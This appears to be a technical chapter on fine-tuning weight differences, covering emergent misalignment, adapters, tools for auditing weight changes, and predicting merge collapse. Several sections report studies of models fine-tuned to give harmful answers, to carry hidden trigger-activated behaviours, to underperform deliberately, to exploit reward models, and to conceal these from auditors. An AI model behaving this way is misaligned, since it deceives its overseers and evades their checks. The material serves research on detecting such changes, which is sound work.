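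Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that didn't mention its flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

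In one control, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, and the same code produced no comparable effect. This makes it harder to predict a change from its training data. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. They also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, so testing on unrelated questions can miss the problem if the trigger is absent.

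Other groups have since reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, at rates of up to 40%, and in open models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Some models and questions show much more of it than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. This fits the idea that the narrow task and the general questions use some of the same internal features, so a change to those features affects both.

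Earlier papers also reported that a little training on good examples quickly removes the effect, but that claim has held up less well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a frozen model with 14 billion weights, alternating between risky and sound financial advice. The misalignment appeared, and at first 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove it so thoroughly that further risky advice didn't bring it back. Then they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The broad effect survived this check, but its size and persistence depend on surface features of the data, such as answer length, that a commit message would not normally record.

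### What adapters do and do not confine

Adapters might seem to be the answer, since they limit a change to a small file beside a frozen base. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether a smaller adapter also has a narrower effect. They trained adapters of different ranks for Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on the same insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used. A second language model judged 800 answers to general questions for each rank:

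| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

The smallest adapter had the broadest effect, while fine-tuning all the weights on the same data gave a rate of about 0.3%. Part of the decline occurred because models with larger adapters answered more of the general questions with code, but the rate also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

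Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to capacity. In their account, the base model contains an internal direction associated with malicious behaviour in general. A rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated solution for writing insecure code, so it pushes the model along this existing direction, which takes less capacity. A larger adapter can learn the narrow skill. Measurements of the models' internal activity support this account, since the shift along that direction was largest at rank 1 and shrank as rank rose.

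The pattern does not hold generally. Models of the same family with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at low rank, and their rates of misaligned answers were about 2% or less throughout. Training the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even when all its weights could change. A developer therefore can't count on either a small or a large adapter to keep a change narrow.

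Blocking the malicious direction didn't reliably reduce misaligned answers either. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering the model away from it during training on the same kind of advice raised that share from about 24% to about 50%, while steering along random directions caused no increase. Like the attention changes in CLIP, the direction contributes to the behaviour but isn't its only possible source.

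Adapters keep the stored change in a separate, identifiable file. The base weights stay unchanged, and unloading the file undoes the change. Separate modules have the same advantages over ordinary fine-tuning. These advantages are much of what Raffel hoped for from adapters.

The effect on behaviour is another matter, because a loaded adapter takes part in every calculation. If a layer of the base turns its input $z$ into $Wz$, the layer with an adapter computes

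$$Wz + BAz,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two thin tables. The addition is zero only if $Az = 0$. With rank 8, $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in $z$ to eight, so an adapter could in principle ignore most kinds of input. But a dataset of coding requests contains no questions about recipes, and the training loss doesn't register what the adapter does to them. Nothing in the training pushes $Az$ towards zero there.

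An adapter's weights sit in a separate file, and a developer can also confine its effect by loading it only for relevant requests. This works as long as some rule sorts the requests correctly before the model sees them. A request to write software for a medical device would go to the coding adapter, and the insecure-code experiments suggest that the adapter could also harm the medical content of the response.

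## Experiments on reading a weight difference

An adapter file lists exactly which numbers a change adds, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept the change needs to know what those numbers do. In the shop's code, a reviewer can learn much of this from the diff, because the name `shipping` indicates what the number is for and any line not in the diff is unchanged. The commit message may also give the programmer's reason.

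A weight difference is also a complete description of a change, since adding it to the base model's weights gives the new model. But its entries have no names, and the effect of each depends on the other weights. Git-Theta, an extension of Git for model weights, lists the groups of parameters that changed but doesn't show what the change does.

Researchers have therefore tried to describe weight differences in words. A description such as "gives risky financial advice" may be true and useful, but nobody could rebuild the fine-tuned model from it, and it may leave out other changes. Before relying on such descriptions, a reviewer would want to know how often they miss a change and how often they report one that never happened.

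### Reading the numbers without running the model

The most direct approach treats the weight difference itself as data. One obstacle is that the same change can have many different files. The network uses only the product of a LoRA adapter's two thin tables, $B$ and $A$. Take a tiny adapter of rank 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.5&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

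The two files differ at every position, yet they make the same change. For higher ranks, any invertible table $G$ gives another equivalent pair, because $(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity by converting every adapter to a standard form. They split the product $BA$ into patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and train a network to predict facts about an adapter from those patterns.

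How well this works depends on what is being predicted. For adapters of a small Llama model, predicted scores on a school science test had a 0.99 correlation with the real ones. Predicting an adapter's type of training data was harder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Han and colleagues reached 0.90 for image adapters trained on faces with particular attributes, but only 0.61 for language adapters trained on texts expressing particular emotions. The network can only choose among labels supplied in advance, so it cannot identify a kind of change that nobody listed.

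In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover free text from adapters. They used skills, which are documents that tell a language model how to do a kind of task, such as reviewing code. They turned each of 37 skills into an adapter, then tried to reconstruct the document from it. A second language model judged what share of the original's key instructions the recovered document contained. As a control, they repeated the tests with an adapter for a different skill.

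The weights were enough to identify a skill. Although adapters for different skills were mostly alike, a trained network matched all 37 to the right document among 237 candidates. Recovering the instructions from the weights was much harder. A writing model that received keywords and similar instructions, both looked up from the weights, covered 22.3% of the key instructions. Adding a learned channel meant to convey the adapter's full content barely improved this. The channel transmitted about one bit per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits.

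Running the adapter worked better. Swadha and colleagues attached it to its base model and trained a small second adapter so that the combined model would write out the document. This recovered 39–44% of the key instructions, compared with about 1.5% for the wrong adapter. But the original supported only 61% of the instructions in the recovered documents, and the rest were made up.

These adapters were trained to reproduce the documents themselves. Developers more often train an adapter on example answers, which don't include the instructions behind them. The same method recovered 1–2% of the instructions from adapters trained this way. Those adapters had still learned much of the skills, since loading one gave 47–58% of the improvement that the original document gave. The recovered documents gave practically none, so a reviewer with only the recovered text would have missed nearly everything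 the change did.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, also run the changed model, but train it to answer a question about the change. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be fine-tuned versions of one base model, $q$ a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and $y_i$ the correct answer for $M_i$. They train a single adapter $A$ to minimize

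$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the model $M_i$ with the adapter loaded and $p$ is the probability it gives to the answer. The question and the adapter are the same every time, so the only thing that can make the answers differ is the weight difference in $M_i$.

The method needs many weight differences with known meanings, so Goel and colleagues made their own. They trained 4,760 adapters of rank 1, using 4,660 for training and holding out 100 for testing. Each adapter makes the model bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only if the request starts with a particular three-digit code. A second language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

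On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the trained adapter scored 4.76. Without the code, asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 general questions scored 1.38. When the researchers put the correct code in front of the 20 questions, the second baseline worked about as well as the adapter. The adapter's advantage is therefore that it reveals a hidden topic without the code, and it kept that advantage when the trigger was an invisible character instead.

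In another experiment, each weight difference came from training on 100 invented news stories about one event, and the task was to give the headline. An adapter trained for this scored 4.22. Then Goel and colleagues tried each adapter on the other task:

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
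| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless outside its own task, so a reviewer would have to know what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter to read it. A code diff, by contrast, works the same way for a new feature and a bug fix.

The method also failed to find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder, and compare it to finding the input for a short program that returns "yes" only if the input has a particular hash. A programmer could not work out that input from the code either, but would see the condition in the diff and could reject the change because of it.

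In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled up the approach to address the failure to transfer. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. They built 682 fine-tuned versions with known behaviours in eight categories, including harmful role-play, odd habits that rarely appear, and deliberate mistakes unless the user gives a password. They trained the adapter for their main tests on six of these categories, then trained it further to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

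The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning hidden behaviours that their makers had trained them not to confess. An automated investigator used the adapter as a tool and made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter did transfer to unfamiliar models, although a case counted as a success even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong.

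A harder case was a model with many related changes. Its makers had trained it to exploit 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed preference was for recipes that contain chocolate. Across 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never mentioned the aim that connected them, which was to get high scores from reward models.

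False alarms are the larger problem. When Shenoy and colleagues loaded the adapter on the unchanged Llama model, many of the behaviours in its answers were made up, based on the adapter's training examples, whereas Git prints nothing when two versions of a file are identical. In a test on deliberate underperformance, 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately described something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that did not. Including 100 harmless role-play models in the training examples also cut the rate of correct descriptions for some misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

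### Reporting changes that nobody planted

In all these tests, the researchers knew the answer because someone had implanted the behaviour. A reviewer is often more worried about side effects, such as emergent misalignment after narrow training. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models can learn to report such side effects. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had published for various purposes, and measured how each one changed the base model's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The task was to say whether an adapter had made the model safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

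They compared a standard introspection adapter with a version of their own, which receives the base model's calculations and the fine-tuning's additions to them as separate inputs. They also tried four baselines. Of the two most accurate, one always gives the most common answer from the training data, and the other, called a probe, is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The table gives accuracy in per cent on models that none of the methods had seen in training:

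| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Version with separate inputs | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

The version with separate inputs beat always giving the most common answer by about 7 or 8 points in three columns and by less than 1 point in the last. This is some evidence that models can report unplanned changes, but their reports are too unreliable to replace safety tests. The questions also named the category, so a reviewer who didn't think to ask about fraud would learn nothing about it.

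### Comparing internal features

Researchers can also run the old and new models on the same text and compare their activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Single activations are as hard to interpret as single weights, so feature-based model diffing first rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. People label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

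A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. If $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on text $x$, it approximates the two models' activations as

$$a_{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad a_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}.$$

The two models share each feature's strength, but the feature has a separate direction $d_j$ in each model. If the direction is long in the fine-tuned model and has a length close to zero in the base, the feature appears to be new. In a good case, this gives a short list of concepts that fine-tuning added, close to the readable diff Chu hoped for in his early note.

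But the list can contain false entries. A crosscoder's training penalizes the use of features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a feature present in both models incurs the penalty twice. An apparent difference between the models can therefore come partly from how the dictionary was trained. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating supposedly new features as hypotheses that need further checks. The list can also miss real changes, because the dictionary only approximates the activations.

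A narrow change is especially easy to miss because it affects so little of the activity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the training to prioritise directions that differ between the two models. In tests on ten models with planted changes, such as false facts, the method found directions that caused the planted behaviours. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched one that doesn't use them and so avoids the considerable extra work of learning a dictionary of features.

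### Comparing outputs

Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduced, needs no access to the models' internal activity. Before a language model picks the next token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. A higher score means a higher probability. For a text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, the method takes the difference

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

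where $\ell^v$ is the score of token $v$. It then turns the differences into a list of words:

1. Run both models on the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each position, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
3. Count how often each token was among them, and list the most frequent ones.

The texts can be unrelated to the fine-tuning. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, even where it would never write the word. Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with an earlier one based on average differences in activations. They diluted the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text, which makes the change harder to detect. At every level of dilution, Diff Mining found more relevant words and was more useful to an automated investigator.

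They also applied it to the model with the 52 supposed preferences and found words related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list, as was "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the preferences involves. The introspection adapter covered about as many, but this test was easier because a word only has to be related to the behaviour. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to examine Kotlin code, but not that the model avoids a particular construction in it. The choice of texts also matters. A preference for colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual texts.

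A variant of the method groups words whose scores rise together. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, it produced a group of baking words, a group of coding words that also included "Cake", and a group of fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from headings in the training documents, so the method can also reveal changes that nobody intended.

The simplest comparison uses only the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding systematic differences between two models' answers to 1,000 real user requests. The plain method has a language model describe the differences in each pair of answers, then groups and summarizes the descriptions. The feature-based method passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that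 are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. It therefore analyses the text of the answers, unlike a crosscoder, which analyses the internal activity of the two models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues checked the resulting descriptions on 500 further requests. The two versions were about equally good at predicting which model would show a behaviour and how often. The plain version usually described a behaviour as a person would, while the feature-based version tended to point to details of the text. For example, when the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% in a newer release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the plain description mentioned tables and the feature-based one mentioned the pipe and hyphen characters that draw them.

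On a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both versions found the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the test cases. Only the plain version detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. On a model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, both versions correctly reported shorter and poorer answers but missed the assumption. A later check showed that the assumption never appeared in the collected answers, so no analysis of those answers could have found it.

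An investigator that chooses its own tests can learn more. Swadha and colleagues had a language-model agent run a base model and an adapted one side by side in a text-based household game and describe what the adapted model had learned. They had trained two adapters to follow an arbitrary rule, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's description stated the right rule in 10 of 12 attempts and never stated a wrong one. But for an adapter that had only learned to play well, descriptions written without access to it helped the base model as much as those written with access. So even a plausible, useful description is weak evidence that its content came from the weight difference.

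### What a complete diff leaves out

Most of these scores measure how often a method finds a change that the researchers already knew about, not how many other changes it missed, because nobody has a full list of those. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this about their own evaluation. If a description claims that a model now gives dangerous advice, a reviewer can test the claim by running the model. But if the description doesn't mention medical answers, the reviewer has no claim to test, and those answers may still have changed.

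A code diff lists every edit but not the consequences. Suppose another file in the shop's project has a function that refunds what the customer paid minus shipping, with the shipping charge hard-coded as 5. The diff that raises the charge to 8 is complete and easy to read, but it doesn't show that every refund will now be 3 too high. The packaging fee that the customer paid twice was a similar case, since both diffs were correct on their own.

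Code reviewers sometimes miss such errors, but they can search the project for every place that calls `total` or mentions shipping, and they know that all the other lines are unchanged. A complete list of changed weights gives them no comparable place to start searching, because even a small change to the weights can affect the model's answer to any request.

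## Experiments on predicting merge conflicts

Git stops and reports a conflict when two changes clash in the text, but a merge operator for weights always returns a complete set of weights, even if the resulting model outputs only runs of zeros. Any warning has to come from an extra calculation, which is useful only if its results differ between good and bad merges. Researchers have tried calculations on the models' weights, internal activity and outputs, mostly in papers from 2026.

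### Sign conflict and TIES-Merging

The most familiar candidate is sign conflict, where one weight difference raises a weight and another lowers it. TIES-Merging, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for sign conflicts and resolves them in three steps:

1. Trim each weight difference by keeping only its largest entries, often the top fifth, and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries and taking the sign of the total.
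3. Average the entries that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

Suppose three groups have changed four weights, and trimming keeps the two largest entries of each difference:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference A | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Difference B | +0.1 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Difference C | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| A after trimming | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
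| B after trimming | 0 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.4 |
| C after trimming | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | none | + |
| TIES result | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Plain average | +0.10 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.27 |

At weight 2, two groups lowered the weight and one raised it. TIES keeps Group B's change because it is larger than the other two combined. TIES detects the conflicts at weights 1 and 2 but resolves them without reporting them, as if Git always kept the longer of two conflicting lines and printed no message.

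A developer could easily make the program list these clashes, but the list would be enormous. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics model and a coding model that both descend from Qwen2.5-7B. The two weight differences had opposite signs at about 42% of the weights, or more than a billion positions. Two unrelated differences would have opposite signs at about half of the weights by chance, so 42% isn't high. Opposite signs also don't always cause interference, as the linear model with the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) showed.

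### Merge collapse

The merged model scored 22.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while the mathematics model scored 84.4%, the coding model 81.8%, and the base model 82.8%. When a merged model performs far worse than the models that went into it, as here, the result is called a merge collapse.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, studied which merges collapse. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of eight short language tasks, then merged the eight versions of each model with five operators. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the tasks on Qwen2.5-7B:

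| Task | Before merging | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 |

Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight published adapters. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group's losses stayed within 10%. Some tasks lost performance under every operator, so Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks, not the operator. That conclusion is too strong, because with Llama-3.1-8B, DARE, which drops entries at random, lost 66% on average, while plain averaging lost 22%.

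Cao and colleagues then tested whether several measures could predict the loss from merging, using all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B versions. Four measures compared the weight differences, including the share of weights with opposite signs. None had a statistically significant correlation with the loss under any merge operator. The distance between the models' hidden states did correlate with the loss for every operator except DARE. They measured this distance by running the models on five examples from each task and comparing the output of the last layer. Because the 28 pairs come from only eight models, the sample is too small to rule out a weak link between sign conflict and loss.

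There is a geometric reason to expect hidden states to matter. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two of the models' hidden states, with squared distances averaged over inputs. No merged model can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both models of that pair, so for any merged weights $\hat\theta$,

$$\max_i\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x;\hat\theta) - h(x;\theta_i)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta^2,$$

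where $h(x;\theta_i)$ is the hidden state of model $i$ on input $x$. No operator can avoid this. But the bound doesn't translate directly into accuracy, because two models can give the same answers with different hidden states.

### A score computed before merging

Lee and colleagues looked for a warning that requires only the weights. They scale all the weight differences to the length of the shortest one and measure how much the differences disagree at each weight. Write $\tau_k(i)$ for the scaled entry of difference $k$ at weight $i$, and $K$ for the number of differences. The disagreement is the variance,

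$$I(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\tau_k(i)^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\tau_k(i)\Big)^2 .$$

Entries of +10 and −10 give 100, entries of +10 and 0 give 25, and two entries of +10 give 0. If the disagreement behaves like random noise, averaging $K$ differences shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. Multiplying the average by a coefficient $c$ before adding it to the base scales the noise by $c$. The score is therefore

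$$c\,\sqrt{\bar I/K},$$

where $\bar I$ is the mean of $I(i)$ over the weights. The statistics take about two minutes of processor time for a model with 7 billion weights.

They tested the score on 22 merges of two to eight models from four model families, using the average over six general benchmarks. Seven merges were destructive, mostly falling more than 10 points below the base. The other fifteen were harmless, which means at most one point below it, and nothing fell in between. Some of the results, with scores in thousandths:

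| Merge | Score | Base | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: Math + Coder | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Math-PRM + Coder | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Math + Finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Coder + Coder-Instruct | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B: math + chat | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: R1-Distill + Tulu-3 | 0.09 | 59.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Math + Coder + Instruct | 0.04 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

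Lee and colleagues set a score threshold of 1.9 after the first nine merges. Five of the seven destructive merges exceeded it, and none of the harmless ones did. They also predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before evaluating them, and were right about twelve. Always predicting "harmless" would have been right for nine. The score correctly identified three of the five destructive merges.

The merge of Coder and Coder-Instruct seems to have collapsed without a conflict between the two contributions. Coder-Instruct is a further-trained version of Coder, so their weight differences from the base are presumably almost the same, yet the merge scored 29 points below the base. Lee and colleagues add the average of the differences to the base at half strength, which puts the merge roughly halfway between the base and the Coder models, and that halfway point seems to be a bad model itself. Their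 standard procedure also merges only the MLP weights and keeps the base's attention weights, which may add to the damage.

Sign conflict predicted destructive merges worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues compared possible predictors by the chance that a random destructive merge scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.98 for their interference score, 0.08 for a measure that closely tracks sign disagreement, and 0.25 for the share of the disagreement that comes from opposing signs. Harmless merges therefore usually had more sign conflict than destructive ones. In one series, they merged two to eight models that they had fine-tuned themselves. The share due to opposing signs rose from 0.34 to 0.70 as they added models, but every merge stayed within a point of the base model.

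The size of the weight differences was the best warning sign, separating the destructive merges from the rest by a wide gap across all 22 merges. This fits the theory, in which interactions grow faster than the changes that cause them. Small changes can oppose each other at half of all weights without doing much harm. But Lee and colleagues did not use size for their advance predictions, so it still needs to be tested on new merges. The evidence is also narrow, because all seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models and five of those merges included a Coder model.

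"Harmless" is a weak standard, too. It compares the merged model with the base on general benchmarks, so a merge that lost everything its contributors had added would still pass. The merge in the last row of the table may be close to this case. It includes the Math and Coder models that collapsed as a pair, but adding the Instruct model cut the score to about a hundredth, probably because the procedure scales all the differences down to the length of the shortest.

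The proposed repair has the same weakness. It prevents the collapse mostly by leaving the base model nearly unchanged. The repair averages the differences, shrinks every entry of the average by a threshold based on the disagreement, and sets most entries to zero. The Math and Coder merge then averages 67.8, almost the same as the base, but the repaired update has only 2.2% of the plain average's length. On harder mathematics problems, the merged model scores 30.2%, below both the base (38.2%) and the Math model (53.6%).

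The score may be more useful during training. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them was harmless. They then trained both for about a billion more tokens at five times the learning rate. Each model got better at its own material, but the score passed the threshold, and the merged model performed 20.3 points below the base model, as they had predicted. A contributor can therefore improve a branch while making it impossible to merge. Software branches that develop separately for too long have a milder version of this problem.

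### Whether the partner matters

A conflict in Git always involves two changes. Two studies reach different conclusions about whether conflicts in weights also depend on the pair of changes, or whether some changes merge badly with any other.

*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai et al., 2026) scored each adapter's mergeability by merging it repeatedly with random sets of other adapters, up to 50 at a time, and measuring how well the merged model still did what the adapter had taught. In one experiment, each of 639 adapters corrected a single factual error of Llama-3.2-3B. The best predictor of mergeability was what the base model already knew. Corrections survived more often when the base model had given the right answer nearly as much probability as its own wrong one. The size of the weight difference correlated only weakly with mergeability, at about 0.1.

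A second experiment used 81 adapters for whole tasks, and tasks on which the base model already did well kept more of their accuracy after merging. The scoring could partly explain this, because if the base model already gets 90% on a task, the merged model can score about 90% even if the adapter's contribution has vanished. The factual corrections avoid this problem because the base model had answered all of those questions wrongly. In the task experiment, size did seem to matter at the extreme, since the adapters that merged worst had clearly larger weight differences than the rest.

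Rahamim and colleagues conclude that how well an adapter merges depends mainly on the adapter itself. They took adapters that had merged well in every random merge and combined them with partners that merged well or badly. The adapters kept nearly the same accuracy with both. The test was lenient because the earlier merges had already shown that these adapters tolerate almost any partner.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, reach the opposite conclusion. They merged all 190 pairs of 20 image-classification models, using two versions of CLIP and five merging operators. Before merging each pair, they computed 28 measures, such as the distance between the weight differences and the similarity of the models' gradients. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the accuracy after merging. To test the formula, they fitted it without the pairs that involved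 a given task, then used it to predict the accuracy of those pairs.

The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the operator and the model. Even at 0.70, the formula explains only about half of the variation. The most useful measures also depended on the operator. Plain averaging, DARE and a method based on singular vectors shared a top five, while task arithmetic and TIES shared another, and the two lists had only two measures in common. In every case, pairs whose gradients were far apart merged worse. So did pairs whose weight differences were far apart, but the effect was much smaller. Zhou and colleagues then penalized large gradients during fine-tuning, which improved the merged models only slightly.

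The two conclusions may be compatible. Rahamim and colleagues average over large random groups of partners, which would hide the effect of any single one, and they relied mainly on one operator designed for adapters. Zhou and colleagues look at pairs, where a partner has the most influence. A team merging two particular models is closer to the situation Zhou and colleagues study, but they have tested their formula only on image models, and it needs example data for each task to compute the gradients.

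### Measuring the interaction directly

Interference might be easier to detect by running the models. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, ran each prompt through the base, the base with change A, the base with change B, and the merged model. The interaction at a given layer is

$$I = h_{AB} - h_{A} - h_{B} + h_{\text{base}},$$

where each $h$ is a hidden state. It is zero if the effects of the two changes simply add up. In the two-weight network from the theory of interference, the same sum for the outputs is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which is the $ab$ term.

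Zhu then subtracted the interaction from the hidden states of collapsed merged models while they ran. If the interaction had caused the collapse, this should have restored performance. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, removing it at the last layer left the score on coding tasks unchanged, and in one with 7 billion, removing it recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. The separate effects of the two changes, added together, were enough to break the model.

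The shop's double packaging fee shows how that can happen. The interaction is 19 − 18 − 18 + 17 = 0, so the two changes add up exactly, but the merged function is still wrong because it charges the fee twice.

A version of the measure that uses only the models' outputs gave almost the same values for four merging operators, although the merged models' performance varied widely. Calculated another way, the measure showed the most interference for TIES in the smaller model, even though TIES performed best there. This reversal did not recur in the larger model. The output measure also changes with the format of the prompt. Measures based on hidden states ranked the operators correctly at both sizes, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding. But they require running the merged model, so they can't be used to predict a bad merge, only to diagnose one. The experiments used only rank-16 adapters,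 and in the larger model only one of three training runs met Zhu's own criterion for collapse.

### Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

If large weight differences cause collapse, models trained by reinforcement learning should merge well, because this kind of training tends to make small changes. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, found that they do. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, then merged the models for different tasks in pairs. The table shows the average loss relative to the unmerged models:

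| Operator | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 22% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 8.3% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 19% | 7.1% |

The advantage held for two other reinforcement-learning algorithms and for base models with 3 and 24 billion weights. Reinforcement learning produced much shorter weight differences than supervised fine-tuning, with a length of 0.78 for mathematics compared with 6.50. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own answers, which already suit it, and to the updates shrinking as its answers improve. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers gave a length of 2.36, so part of the first effect doesn't require reinforcement learning.

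The direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. Ren and colleagues also moved each model by the same distance in a random direction, which did little harm to either kind, but moving a supervised model towards its merge partner did hurt it.

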